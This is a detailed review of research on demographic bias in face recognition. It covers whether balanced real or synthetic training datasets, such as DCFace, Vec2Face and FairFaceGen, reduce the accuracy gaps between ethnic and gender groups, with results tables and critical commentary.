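Balancing a dataset by one attribute doesn't balance it by others. Sarridis and colleagues trained a network on a set balanced by skin tone. At a false match rate of 1%, its true match rate was 86.2% for Asian men and 74.5% for Asian women. The difference between Caucasian men and women was less than one percentage point.

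### Is an equal split the least biased one?

In the most thorough test, splitting the training data equally among ethnic groups gave neither the fairest nor the most accurate results. Gwilliam and colleagues drew 89 training sets from BUPT-Balancedface, each with 5,000 people and 18 images per person, and varied only the ethnic mix. They measured bias as the variance of the four groups' accuracies on RFW.

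With ArcFace, the equal split had an average accuracy of 74.8% and a variance of 13.5. A set with 40% African people and 20% from each other group had an average of 75.6% and a variance of 9.4. The gaps narrowed mainly because African accuracy rose by almost 3 points, while Caucasian accuracy fell by only 0.35 points and the other two groups gained slightly.

The set with the lowest variance was 25% African and 75% Asian, with no Caucasian or Indian people, but it is a poor mix to copy. In a separate experiment, ArcFace networks trained only on Asian faces had low accuracy on every group, between 59% and 72%, so a mostly Asian set probably narrows the gaps by making accuracy low for everyone.

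The exact best mix is also uncertain. A set with 30% African people had a variance of 8.2, but replacing just 83 of those people with Asian people raised it to 11.9. Such a small change shouldn't have that large an effect, so much of the variation between mixes is probably noise. The general advantage of adding African faces is more believable, because it appeared in many mixes and with a second type of network. But these networks were only around 75% accurate, far below a network trained on the full dataset, and the best mix may be different at that scale.

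Equal numbers may also fail to close the gaps because people within a group vary in appearance. Neto and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate how strongly each face in BUPT-Balancedface resembles each of the four ethnic groups, then averaged each person's scores across their images. Their simplest method finds the group whose members have the lowest average score for their own label, removes its lowest-scoring person, and repeats. The groups end up with unequal numbers of people but more similar average scores.

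After removing 3,500 people this way, average accuracy was 94.65%, compared with 94.36% after removing the same number at random. The standard deviation between groups was 1.13 points, compared with 1.39 for random removal. With half the people removed, both methods averaged 91.75%, but the standard deviation was 0.55 points with this method and 1.62 with random removal. Accuracy was 1.8 points lower on Caucasian faces than with random removal, but 1.0 points higher on African faces and 1.1 points higher on Asian faces.

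The gaps also narrowed when the researchers first used the classifier to correct the ethnic labels, so the low scores of mislabelled people probably do not explain the whole benefit. Because a high score only means that the classifier assigns someone to an ethnic group with high confidence, the method may favour stereotypical faces over the variety in a real population.

### Causes that counting people cannot remove

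Some of the gap comes from the photographs used to test or operate a system, and no training mix can change those. Albiero and colleagues checked several suspected causes of the gender gap by restricting the test images. They measured how well an ArcFace network separated mated from non-mated pairs with

$$d'=\frac{|\mu_m-\mu_n|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_m^2+\sigma_n^2)/2}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the mated (*m*) and non-mated (*n*) scores. A higher value means less overlap. The table shows how far men's d′ exceeded women's:

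| Test images | MORPH, white | MORPH, African American | Notre Dame | AFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.38 | 1.62 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Neutral expression only | 1.03 | 1.53 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Head neither raised nor lowered | 1.29 | 1.73 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| Forehead visible | 1.34 | 1.47 | 1.46 | – |
| Women without make-up | 0.87 | – | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Make-up had the largest effect, but removing it closed only 22% to 37% of the gap. Without make-up, the network gave higher similarity scores to different photographs of the same woman, presumably because the presence of make-up no longer varied between them. It also gave higher scores to photographs of *different* women, which would increase false matches. Expression explained a smaller part of the gap, as women smiled more often in the photographs, and head angle explained almost none.

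Hairstyle has a larger effect when researchers consider the whole visible face instead of only the forehead. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review of experiments at Notre Dame and the Florida Institute of Technology, reports that the face occupies 25% to 45% of most women's mugshots and 45% to 70% of most men's. Women's hair more often covers their ears and the sides of their faces. Researchers masked the areas that rarely show face in women's pictures, then matched each woman's image with a man's in which nearly the same pixels showed face. Women's FNMR became as low as men's or slightly lower for white and African American people, and the gap narrowed for Asian people. The researchers used the same network as before, which was trained mostly on men.

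The result is less clear in web photographs. Wu and Bowyer (2023), in *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, found that equalising how much of the face is visible reduced the gender gap in mated scores by 24% on average, but hardly changed it for Indian people. When they also excluded men with facial hair, the gap for Black people grew to about twice its original size. Men may be harder to recognise when they have a beard in one photograph but not in another, which would hide part of the disadvantage women face.

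Image quality affects ethnic groups unequally too. When Wang and Deng added blur or noise to RFW images, accuracy fell faster for African faces than for Caucasian ones, even when the network was trained on BUPT-Balancedface.

Wu and Bowyer argue that a fair *test* set therefore needs similar pose, brightness, image quality and label accuracy in every group. One-to-one comparison doesn't require equal numbers of people, since the scores had much the same distribution whether they sampled 50, 100 or 200 people per group. They built a test set, BA-test, from VGGFace2, the source of BFW, and screened the photographs for these factors. The gaps were smaller on BA-test, so poor test images had exaggerated them. At a threshold that gave white men the same FMR on both sets, Asian women's FMR was 53 times white men's on BFW and 16 times on BA-test. For Black women, the ratio fell only from 36 to 30.

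The evidence for other popular explanations is weaker. The 2023 review describes a test on African American men in which falsely matched pairs had almost the same range of skin tones as ordinary non-mated pairs. If dark skin itself caused false matches, the darkest-skinned people should appear more often in the falsely matched pairs. Matching men and women on the variation in their face height, or on the ratio of width to height, didn't noticeably change the gender gap.

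Women also still had a higher FMR when researchers equalised the visible face. The review attributes this to women's faces being inherently more similar to one another than men's. This goes further than the evidence, because the similarity scores came from a network trained on a set that was only about 27% female. Women had higher TMRs than men on the mugshots when the training set was all female, so the training set's gender mix clearly matters. But the gap in favour of men persisted when the training set was balanced, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

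Changing the training method may reduce false matches that remain after balancing. Linghu and colleagues added a second loss to ArcFace that pushes each face away from the ten most similar faces of other people in the same ethnic group. They trained ArcFace with and without this loss on the same balanced dataset, BUPT-Balancedface. With their larger network, the added loss lowered the Gini index of the FMRs on BFW from 0.64 to 0.34 and raised the TMR from 78.0% to 79.9%. With the smaller network, the index fell only from 0.44 to 0.42.

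## Are synthetic faces realistic enough to train on?

Generated faces are realistic enough to train a network about as accurate as one trained on CASIA-WebFace, the small real dataset researchers usually compare them with. By 2025, the best synthetic dataset of the same size came within 0.6 points of it, and some larger ones beat it. Networks trained on the largest real datasets still make less than half as many errors. The generators also depend on real photographs, and their output tends to be worst for groups that were rare in those photographs.

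### From one portrait to a dataset

Most generators first create fictional people, each usually represented by one portrait or embedding. They then make many images of each person in different poses and lighting, and label them all as that person.

*DCFace* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a diffusion model for each step. The first model, trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr, generated 200,000 portraits. The researchers discarded faces with sunglasses and faces too similar to each other or to anyone in CASIA-WebFace, which left about 43,000 people. Their largest dataset has 60,000 identity labels, so some of its people may be near-duplicates.

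The second model is meant to combine the person in a portrait with the pose, lighting and image quality of a real photograph from CASIA-WebFace. No real examples of such combinations exist, so Kim and colleagues trained it on pairs of photographs of the same person. The model received one photograph as the portrait, along with a style summary and a noisy copy of the other, and had to remove the noise. This training risks teaching the model to take everything, including identity, from the style summary, so that it ignores the portrait when the two images show different people.

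To prevent this, the style summary divides the photograph's features into a grid of 5 by 5 squares and keeps only averages and spreads, which carry little detail about identity. The training loss also includes

$$L_{\mathrm{ID}}=-\gamma_t\cos\big(F(x_{\mathrm{id}}),F(\hat{x})\big)-(1-\gamma_t)\cos\big(F(x_{\mathrm{sty}}),F(\hat{x})\big)$$

where *F* is an existing recognition network, *x*_id is the portrait, *x*_sty is the style photograph and x̂ is the model's current guess at the finished image. The weight γ_t falls from 1 to 0 as the noise disappears, so the portrait matters most at the start, when the model is settling the main features of the face.

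Both terms were necessary. Kim and colleagues trained recognition networks on 10,000 generated people with 50 images each. With both terms, average accuracy on five benchmarks (LFW, CFP-FP, CPLFW, AgeDB and CALFW) was 89.04%. With only the portrait term it was 84.75%, and with only the style term training failed and accuracy was no better than chance. "Average accuracy" below refers to these five benchmarks.

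### Starting from embeddings

Two later methods start with points in a recognition network's embedding space. The network places different people far apart, so points that are far apart should produce faces of different people.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *HyperFace*, spread 10,000 points over a sphere so that the two closest are as far apart as possible:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \min_{i\neq j}\ d(x_i,x_j)\quad\text{with }\lVert x_i\rVert=1$$

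Some points on the sphere may not correspond to any possible face. The researchers therefore start from the embeddings of faces made by StyleGAN, an older image generator, and add a penalty for moving too far from such embeddings. They then repeatedly push the closest pair of points apart. Finally, a diffusion model called Arc2Face turns each point into images, with a little random noise added to the embedding so that the images vary.

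Wu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Vec2Face*, found that such careful spacing is hardly needed, because random points in 512 dimensions are nearly always far apart. They drew 300,000 embeddings at random from a distribution modelled on real ones and rejected any whose similarity to an earlier one exceeded 0.3, which eliminated only 1.7%. Their generator had learned to rebuild real photographs from embeddings, so a slightly altered embedding gives a slightly different picture. To make more images of a person, they added noise to that person's embedding, keeping its similarity to the original at 0.5 or above.

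Most of the resulting faces looked straight ahead, like those in the training photographs, so the researchers adjusted some embeddings step by step until the image had the desired head angle and quality, as measured by other networks. This raised average accuracy from 88.04% to 92.00%, and accuracy on CFP-FP, which compares frontal faces with profiles, from 76.56% to 88.97%.

All three methods rely on large collections of real faces:

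| Dataset | Real photographs behind the generator | Recognition networks used |
|---|---|---|
| DCFace | FFHQ for portraits, CASIA-WebFace for the second step | Networks trained on CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M |
| HyperFace | FFHQ through StyleGAN, WebFace42M through Arc2Face | ArcFace |
| Vec2Face | A million images of 50,000 people from WebFace4M, plus embeddings of MS1MV2 | An ArcFace network trained on Glint360K, which has 17 million images |

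This makes comparisons with CASIA-WebFace less fair than they look. A synthetic dataset with half a million images can contain information from many millions of real ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced *F* with a larger network trained on WebFace4M, accuracy rose from 89.04% to 89.89%, even though the generator was not trained on any WebFace4M images. They left that version out of their comparison with real data to keep it fair.

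Generated people can also resemble real ones. Wu and colleagues replaced 1,194 of their 300,000 generated people because they were too similar to someone in the training photographs. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025), a review of 25 synthetic datasets, still found signs that real identities had leaked into Vec2Face. DigiFace-1M avoids the dependence on web photographs because Microsoft rendered it from 3D scans of 511 people who had consented. However, its faces look unnatural, and networks trained on it are less accurate.

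### Distinct people, varied pictures, reliable labels

Kim and colleagues measured three properties of a generated dataset. Uniqueness is the share of its labelled people who are distinct from one another. Consistency is the share of images that a recognition network places close to the average for their label. Diversity is the share of real images whose style falls within the range of the generated ones. Changing the grid in DCFace's style summary trades consistency against diversity:

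| Dataset | Uniqueness | Consistency | Diversity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynFace (2021) | 8.0% | 99.7% | 13.1% | 74.75% |
| DigiFace-1M | 17.8% | 99.7% | 29.7% | 83.45% |
| DCFace, one square | 97.8% | 99.9% | 44.2% | 79.28% |
| DCFace, 3 × 3 | 95.6% | 98.1% | 70.3% | 85.79% |
| DCFace, 5 × 5 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 77.3% | 89.04% |
| DCFace, 7 × 7 | 69.0% | 59.4% | 79.5% | 50.00% |

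With one square, every label is reliable, but the pictures are too alike for the network to learn much from them. With 49 squares, the images also pick up the identity of the person in the style photograph, so many show the wrong person and training fails. SynFace is limited instead by its generator, which can produce fewer than 500 distinct people, so a dataset with 10,000 labels forces the network to separate faces that look the same.

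Vec2Face showed a similar pattern. Before any adjustment of head angle or quality, the smallest amount of noise gave an average accuracy of 82.71%, a wider mixture gave 88.04%, and adding even stronger noise lowered it to 85.75%. Reducing the average similarity between people from 0.88 to 0.01 raised accuracy from 64.62% to 88.04%, but reducing it further to 0.003 lowered accuracy to 86.60%.

Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, argue that inconsistent identity had become the main obstacle. They compared five synthetic datasets with the real faces in CASIA-WebFace on nine attributes, including age, brightness and head angle, and found that the synthetic faces already varied about as much. CASIA-WebFace had the second-smallest variation in head angle, yet it gave the best accuracy on CFP-FP. But identities were markedly less consistent in most of the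 synthetic datasets, and some images labelled as the same person visibly differed in race or gender. Their new generator changes head angle with less damage to identity. With 10,000 people, it averaged 93.89% accuracy, compared with 92.00% for the original Vec2Face.

Consistency alone doesn't make a dataset good for training, though. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared a million pairs of images of the same person and a million pairs of different people from each of the available datasets. HyperFace had the lowest equal error rate, 0.7%, so a recognition network could tell its people apart almost perfectly. CemiFace, which was designed to contain images that only moderately resemble the starting face, had an equal error rate of 7.3%. Yet at 10,000 people and 500,000 images, a recogniser trained on CemiFace averaged 92.30% accuracy, against 89.50% for one trained on HyperFace.

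Pairs of HyperFace images of the same person had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.30 for CemiFace, so its images of each person were probably too alike. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's own tests support this, as average accuracy rose from 89.3% to 90.7% when they added more noise to the embeddings.

### Attractive pictures can make poor training data

A good (low) FID doesn't show that a dataset has these properties, because FID doesn't use the labels. Kim and colleagues calculated it for three datasets, against both the sharp portraits in FFHQ and the rougher web photographs in CASIA-WebFace.

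| Dataset | FID against FFHQ | FID against CASIA-WebFace | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynFace | 21.75 | 38.48 | 74.75% |
| DCFace | 35.45 | 13.67 | 89.56% |
| DigiFace-1M | 68.67 | 71.65 | 83.45% |

(DCFace's accuracy is half a point higher here than before because the researchers repeated each person's original portrait five times.)

SynFace seems the most realistic when compared with FFHQ, but the network trained on it performs worst. CASIA-WebFace is a better reference for this purpose, and DCFace ranks first against it. Even with this reference, DigiFace-1M has a much worse FID than SynFace, yet the network trained on DigiFace-1M is almost nine points more accurate than the one trained on SynFace.

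Image quality can mislead in the same way. GANDiffFace contains about 540,000 unusually sharp images of 10,000 people, each 512 by 512 pixels, but training on it gave an average accuracy of only 79.8% in Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel's tests. Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that a recognition network classified many of its mated pairs as different people. They describe CemiFace's images as quite distorted, yet its average accuracy is more than 12 percentage points higher than GANDiffFace's.

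Appearance still matters, however. Kim and colleagues added 40,000 real photographs of 2,000 people to the 1.2 million images in DigiFace-1M, and average accuracy rose from 86.37% to 92.67%. Adding the same photographs to a DCFace set of similar size raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, but DCFace's generator had already learned from real photographs. This relatively small set of photographs apparently supplied much of what DigiFace-1M's 3D renderings lacked.

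### From SynFace to the best results of 2025

In Kim and colleagues' comparison, models trained on SynFace's synthetic faces were about 20 points less accurate than models trained on the real faces in CASIA-WebFace. The gap was nearly 27 points in a later reproduction. DCFace narrowed the gap to about five points in 2023.

Two competitions called FRCSyn followed in 2024. In the first, entrants could use synthetic images from DCFace and GANDiffFace and real ones from CASIA-WebFace and FFHQ. The best results came from combining real and synthetic faces. The second had separate categories for up to 500,000 synthetic images, for unlimited synthetic images, and for 500,000 synthetic images plus CASIA-WebFace. According to Borsukiewicz and colleagues, some teams' networks, trained only on synthetic faces, beat networks trained on real data.

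Generating more images has not always helped. In SDFR, another 2024 competition, every team used at least some images from IDiff-Face, a dataset generated by a diffusion model. The winning entry used 1.7 million images but was only slightly more accurate than the original IDiff-Face network, which used half a million.

The table compares the datasets' average accuracies at equal size (about 10,000 people and 500,000 images) and for the best version of each. VariFace, VIGFace, MorphFace and UIFace all use diffusion models. CASIA-WebFace has 10,500 people and 490,000 images, and averages 94.70% accuracy in Borsukiewicz and colleagues' comparison.

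| Dataset | Year | Accuracy at equal size | Best version | Its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCFace | 2023 | 89.56% | 60,000 people, 1.2 million images | 91.21% |
| HyperFace | 2024 | 89.50% | 50,000 people, 3.2 million images | 91.60% |
| Vec2Face | 2024 | 92.00% | 300,000 people, 15 million images | 93.52% |
| VIGFace | 2024 | 92.56% | 120,000 people, 6 million images | 94.91% |
| VariFace | 2024 | 94.11% | 60,000 people, 6 million images | 95.67% |
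| MorphFace | 2025 | 93.32% | 24,000 people, 1.2 million images | 94.17% |
| UIFace | 2025 | 93.27% | 30,000 people, 1.5 million images | 94.54% |
| Vec2Face+ | 2025 | 93.89% | 300,000 people, 12 million images | 94.93% |

No synthetic dataset in the table beats CASIA-WebFace at equal size. VariFace comes closest. It first generates a demographically balanced set of people, then produces images that differ from each person's original face by a controlled amount, and removes those that differ too much. The dataset hasn't been released, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

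The largest versions of VariFace, VIGFace and Vec2Face+ beat CASIA-WebFace, but VariFace needed about twelve times as many images. Wu and colleagues describe Vec2Face+ as the first synthetic dataset to beat CASIA-WebFace on average accuracy, although VariFace's higher figure dates from the year before. Their lead of 0.14 points over their own CASIA-WebFace network is too small to mean much, because published averages for CASIA-WebFace range from 94.4% to 94.8% depending on how researchers train the network.

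Adding more generated people eventually stops improving accuracy. Vec2Face's accuracy fell to 93.24% when the dataset grew from 300,000 people to 400,000. However, synthetic faces can supplement real ones: adding 10,000 people from Vec2Face to CASIA-WebFace, a dataset of real faces, raised average accuracy from 94.79% to 95.50%.

### CASIA-WebFace is a weak standard

The gap looks much larger against other real datasets. Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared networks of the same design on LFW, CFP-FP and AgeDB:

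| Training set | People | Images | Average on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glint360K, real | 360,000 | 17 million | 99.14% |
| MS1MV2, real | 87,000 | 5.8 million | 98.66% |
| VGGFace2, real | 9,000 | 3.3 million | 97.35% |
| VariFace, synthetic | 60,000 | 6 million | 97.22% |
| CASIA-WebFace, real | 11,000 | 0.5 million | 96.52% |

MS1MV2 is the fairest comparison for VariFace because it has nearly the same number of images. The network trained on VariFace makes about twice as many errors as the one trained on MS1MV2 (2.78% against 1.34%). The review's conclusion that synthetic data are a viable alternative therefore holds only for uses that can tolerate the higher error rate.

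Networks trained on CASIA-WebFace perform especially badly on IJB-C, the benchmark with many poor-quality images. In the 2024 Vec2Face paper, a network trained on 10,000 synthetic people had a true match rate (TMR) of 86.96% at a false match rate of 0.01%, compared with 83.44% for the network trained on CASIA-WebFace. But the best published result for CASIA-WebFace is higher than 86.96%, and the Vec2Face network wrongly rejects about six times as many mated pairs as the best network trained on WebFace42M.

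Testing on IJB-C also reveals weaknesses that don't show up on LFW. The network trained on DCFace scored 98.55% on LFW, less than a point below the one trained on CASIA-WebFace. On IJB-C its TMR was 69.92%, so it failed to recognise about three in ten mated pairs.

Synthetic training data work particularly badly for people who look alike. On DoppelVer, a test of lookalikes, the best Vec2Face dataset reached 90.49% accuracy, compared with 95.11% for CASIA-WebFace. Wu and colleagues tested 11 synthetic datasets on identical twins in 2025, and only one did better than random guessing. They blame the way generators define identity. Vec2Face keeps the similarity between different people's embeddings at or below 0.3, and it labels images as the same person if their similarity to the original embedding is at least 0.5. The training data therefore never include two different people who look as alike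 as twins do.

### Groups that the generator rarely saw

A generator learns by reducing its average error over its training photographs. A group that makes up 1% of the photographs has little effect on that average, and the photographs include few different people from that group. The faces generated for the group may therefore look less natural or be variations on a handful of people.

Results on RFW, the benchmark with four ethnic groups, fit this explanation. Borsukiewicz and colleagues list results for 12 synthetic datasets, ten of which gave their lowest accuracy on African faces. With Vec2Face, accuracy was 84.15% on African faces and 90.28% on Caucasian ones. The three real datasets they list all gave their lowest accuracy on Asian faces. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because Indian faces are also scarce in common training photographs, and accuracy on them was usually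 higher than on African faces.

StyleGAN2, which learned from FFHQ, shows how extreme the imbalance can be. Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2*, generated 10,000 random faces and ran a race classifier on them. It labelled over 6,500 as Caucasian, 171 as African and 26 as Indian. The researchers wanted equal numbers without retraining the generator, so they searched for the rarer faces. StyleGAN2 makes each image from a list of numbers called a latent vector, and the search works as follows:

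1. Try random latent vectors until the classifier assigns a face to the target group.
2. Make small random changes to that vector to get several neighbours.
3. Keep the neighbours that lie farther from the starting point and whose faces the classifier still assigns to the group.
4. Repeat the second and third steps from each vector kept, and start again elsewhere before the new faces begin to look alike.

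Finding 1,000 Black faces took 17 minutes instead of 14 hours, and 1,000 Indian faces took 31 minutes instead of 12.5 hours. The researchers then changed each person's expression, pose and lighting. The full dataset has 50,000 people from each of six groups, with 45 images per person, or 13.5 million in total.

The 300,000 people are probably not all distinct. A recognition network matched only a tiny share of the pairs, but each person forms a pair with 299,999 others. If one pair in 100,000 matched, each person would have three lookalikes on average. *Zero-Shot Demographically Unbiased Image Generation From an Existing Biased StyleGAN* (Jain, Dholakia et al., 2024) cites an estimate that StyleGAN models can produce about 1.43 million distinct people. If their demographics matched those of the random faces, only about 3,700 would look Indian. The search may find more, but 50,000 seems optimistic.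 The researchers expect less diversity in the rarer groups, and they found very few Middle Eastern women.

The 2023 study trained networks on the generated faces first and then on real photographs from VGGFace2. The two synthetic versions, w-50k and z-50k, come from searches of two different latent spaces in StyleGAN2. The table gives average accuracy on RFW, followed by the gap in points between the best and worst groups:

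| Loss function | VGGFace2 only | w-50k, then VGGFace2 | z-50k, then VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 77.59%, gap 8.68 | 79.32%, gap 6.65 | 79.07%, gap 7.17 |
| AdaFace | 76.59%, gap 12.34 | 75.92%, gap 13.62 | 77.98%, gap 10.25 |
| ElasticFace | 73.75%, gap 6.86 | 79.49%, gap 7.51 | 78.69%, gap 8.20 |

With ArcFace, the synthetic faces improved accuracy for every group and narrowed the gap between groups. With ElasticFace, they improved accuracy even more, but helped Caucasian faces more than the group with the lowest accuracy. With AdaFace, the result depended on the latent space, and w-50k lowered accuracy on African faces from 70.18% to 68.40%.

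These gains may be weak evidence that well-trained systems would improve too. The ArcFace network trained only on VGGFace2 scored 81.95% on LFW, whereas Borsukiewicz and colleagues list 99.55% for a network trained on the same dataset. Almost any extra training might have improved such a weak network.

The benefit was smaller when the real photographs came from BUPT-Balancedface, which gave a much stronger baseline. ArcFace's average accuracy on RFW was 93.76% without synthetic faces and 93.67% with z-50k. A smaller synthetic set, with 15,000 people per group and 25 images of each, raised accuracy to 94.39%. In 2024 the researchers reported gains of 0.48 to 1.64 points after limiting z-50k to the four groups that RFW tests. Every network in both studies also trained on real photographs, so the experiments don't show how accurate a system would be if trained only on these 13.5 million faces.

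## Do balanced synthetic faces make recognition fairer, and what does each group lose?

Training on balanced synthetic faces can make a network's errors more equal across groups, but accuracy is usually lower for every group than after training on a similar number of real people. Balancing itself lowers accuracy by about a point at most, and the rest of the loss comes from using generated faces. In one experiment, Caucasian faces lost the most accuracy, which narrowed the gap between groups. In another, African faces usually lost the most, and the gap widened with one generator. Some of the fairness measures in this research also improve when a network gets worse at recognising everyone.

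### Balancing is cheap and generation is expensive

In *Toward Fairer Face Recognition Datasets*, Fournier-Montgieux, Soumm and colleagues (2024) measured the two losses separately. They made three balanced versions of DCFace, a dataset whose generator combines a portrait of a fictional person with the style of a real photograph. For all three, they labelled the portraits with the FairFace classifier and aimed for equal numbers of each combination of ethnicity and gender. For the second version, they also chose style photographs that balanced age, and for the third, both age and head pose.

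They trained the same network design on each dataset, using about 10,000 people and 50 images per person. They tested each trained network on the usual five benchmarks and two harder sets: LFW-C, a version of LFW in which the pairs of different people look alike, and FAVCI2D, which is larger and more demographically varied.

| Training set | Ethnic balance | Mean accuracy, seven tests | LFW-C | FAVCI2D |
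|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, real | 46.9 | 92.07% | 89.39% | 81.70% |
| DCFace, original | 55.6 | 83.98% | 77.67% | 72.84% |
| Balanced by ethnicity and gender | 92.8 | 83.14% | 73.01% | 73.53% |
| Also by age | 92.2 | 83.31% | 73.70% | 73.51% |
| Also by age and pose | 90.0 | 84.15% | 77.40% | 74.09% |

(Ethnic balance would be 100 if all four groups were equally common.)

Replacing real faces with DCFace lowered mean accuracy by 8.1 points. Balancing DCFace changed the mean by between −0.8 and +0.2 points. The researchers attribute the small drops to a narrower range of ages or poses, but that doesn't fit the age-balanced version, which has slightly more even ages and poses than the original. The drops of four to five points on LFW-C are less likely to be due to chance, though they nearly disappeared when the researchers also balanced pose.

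Balancing also made false matches more even. To show this, the researchers used a regression on the FAVCI2D results, which separates the effect of ethnicity from those of gender, age and pose. If the white people in a test set were also older, for example, a simple comparison of error rates would mix up the two. Their model is

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1X_1+\dots+\beta_kX_k$$

where *P* is the probability that the network judges a pair correctly. The *X*s record the two people's ethnicity, gender and age and the difference in head pose, and each β shows how much one of these shifts the odds while the others stay fixed. The researchers fitted the model separately to mated and non-mated pairs, with one threshold for everybody, and concentrated on pairs in which both people belong to the same group.

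With the fully balanced version of DCFace, false match rates for Asian and Indian people no longer differed significantly from the rate for white people. The researchers don't claim the same for Black people. With every training set, the network accepted a larger share of mated pairs for Asian, Black and Indian people than for white people, and balancing reduced this difference too. A network that gives a group higher scores on *all* its pairs would produce both more false matches and fewer false rejections for that group.

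A difference that isn't statistically significant may still exist. Even at the threshold used, which gave the highest accuracy, the network misjudged about a quarter of the pairs. Its false match rate was probably far too high for real use, and the groups might compare differently at a stricter threshold.

### Imbalance inherited from real photographs

Generators need deliberate balancing because they tend to copy the mix of people in their training photographs. In *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition*, Huber, Luu and colleagues (2024) used classifiers to compare three synthetic datasets with the real datasets used to train their generators. The classifiers labelled 80.5% of the images in CASIA-WebFace as white, and 80.2% in SFace-60, whose generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace. The white share was 66.9% in FFHQ, and 69.6% and 71.4% in two datasets from a generator trained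 on FFHQ.

Gender may have become less balanced. Men made up 55% of CASIA-WebFace and either 61% or 67% of SFace-60, depending on which of two inconsistent printed figures is right. SFace-60 has a synthetic counterpart for each person in CASIA-WebFace, so the generator must have given some women male counterparts.

DCFace is even more skewed. In *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness*, Atzori, Cosseddu and colleagues (2024) ran an ethnicity classifier on the dataset's 10,000 people, and it labelled 8,290 as Caucasian and 252 as African.

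A dataset with the same number of faces in each group can still have less variety in some groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) found that generated faces varied less than real ones in every group, and that the gap was about twice as large for non-white groups as for white ones. Groups with more uniform faces also had higher false match rates. The study used the faces to test recognition systems, but similar uniformity in a training set would give the network fewer distinct examples of the groups that need them most.

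Differences in recognition performance between groups persist with newer synthetic datasets. In their 2025 paper on Vec2Face+, Wu and colleagues found that the difference between the best and worst groups was significantly larger for networks trained on synthetic faces than for one trained on real faces. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (2026) reports that training on synthetic low-resolution faces raised accuracy without systematically reducing the differences in false match rates on RFW. African faces had the highest false match rate in every test, and Caucasian faces had the lowest.

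### FairFaceGen: smaller gaps, lower accuracy for everyone

Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*, used written prompts to balance their dataset, FairFaceGen. They gave the same prompts to two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1-dev. The prompts requested 200 faces for each of the 56 combinations of two genders, seven age ranges and four races (white, Black, East Asian and Hispanic), or 11,200 people. They also varied hairstyle, lighting, background and camera at random.

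The researchers then made more images of each person in two ways, using either Arc2Face, which generates a face from an embedding, or a set of four IP-Adapters, add-ons that let an image generator copy a face from a picture. They trained a ResNet-50 with the AdaFace loss on each resulting dataset and on several existing ones. On RFW they used one threshold for all four groups, because giving each group its own would make the results look better.

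| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace42M, 10,000 people, real | 81.80% | 84.20% | 90.12% | 85.12% | 85.31% | 3.03 |
| Stable Diffusion, IP-Adapters | 74.60% | 74.58% | 77.18% | 75.43% | 75.45% | 1.06 |
| Stable Diffusion, Arc2Face, 24 images each | 78.17% | 78.45% | 81.42% | 77.73% | 78.94% | 1.45 |
| Flux, IP-Adapters | 68.25% | 71.45% | 74.12% | 69.25% | 70.77% | 2.25 |
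| HyperFace | 74.88% | 81.50% | 86.27% | 83.32% | 81.49% | 4.18 |
| DCFace | 73.33% | 79.38% | 86.22% | 82.00% | 80.23% | 4.67 |

The Stable Diffusion set with IP-Adapters cut the spread in accuracy between groups by about two-thirds compared with the real faces. But accuracy fell for every group, by 7.2 points for African faces, 9.6 for Asian, 9.7 for Indian and 12.9 for Caucasian. The spread narrowed only because the groups that started with higher accuracy lost more. A shortage of images doesn't explain the loss, because the two sets have similar numbers of people and the synthetic one has more images per person (33 against an average of 22).

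FairFaceGen compares more favourably with other *synthetic* datasets. With Arc2Face and 24 images per person, its accuracy on African faces was 3.3 points higher than HyperFace's and 4.8 points higher than DCFace's. Someone who had ruled out real photographs would therefore get better results from FairFaceGen for the worst-served group, but worse results for the other three.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from balancing, because the researchers didn't train on an unbalanced set from the same generator. Flux received the same prompts as Stable Diffusion, but with IP-Adapters its spread was twice as large and its accuracy was lower for every group. The researchers note that Flux makes polished portraits, while Stable Diffusion's images look more like ordinary photographs.

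The prompts also left out Indian people, one of the four groups that RFW tests. Recognition accuracy on Indian faces was the second-highest with all six existing datasets in the comparison, but the lowest with four of the eight versions of FairFaceGen. The difference between Indian faces and the rest was small, but it suggests that balancing a dataset across one list of groups can disadvantage a group that isn't on the list.

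### More images per person can backfire

Korshunov and colleagues also varied the number of Arc2Face images per person and kept everything else fixed. The table shows average accuracy on the five usual benchmarks and the true match rate (TMR) on IJB-C at a false match rate of 0.01%.

| Images per person | Stable Diffusion: five benchmarks | IJB-C | Flux: five benchmarks | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
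| 8 | 80.1% | 60.6% | 78.5% | 57.8% |
| 16 | 85.0% | 68.9% | 83.2% | 69.2% |
| 24 | 85.8% | 27.0% | 84.2% | 68.8% |
| 32 | 86.2% | 9.0% | 84.7% | 19.9% |

Training on the real WebFace42M subset gave 93.3% on the five benchmarks and 89.5% on IJB-C. Going from 8 to 16 synthetic images improved every result. Beyond 16, results on the five benchmarks kept improving slowly, while those on IJB-C fell sharply. Training on the Stable Diffusion set with IP-Adapters, which had the smallest spread on RFW, gave 58.6% on IJB-C. That means about four in ten mated pairs were missed, compared with one in ten after training on the real data.

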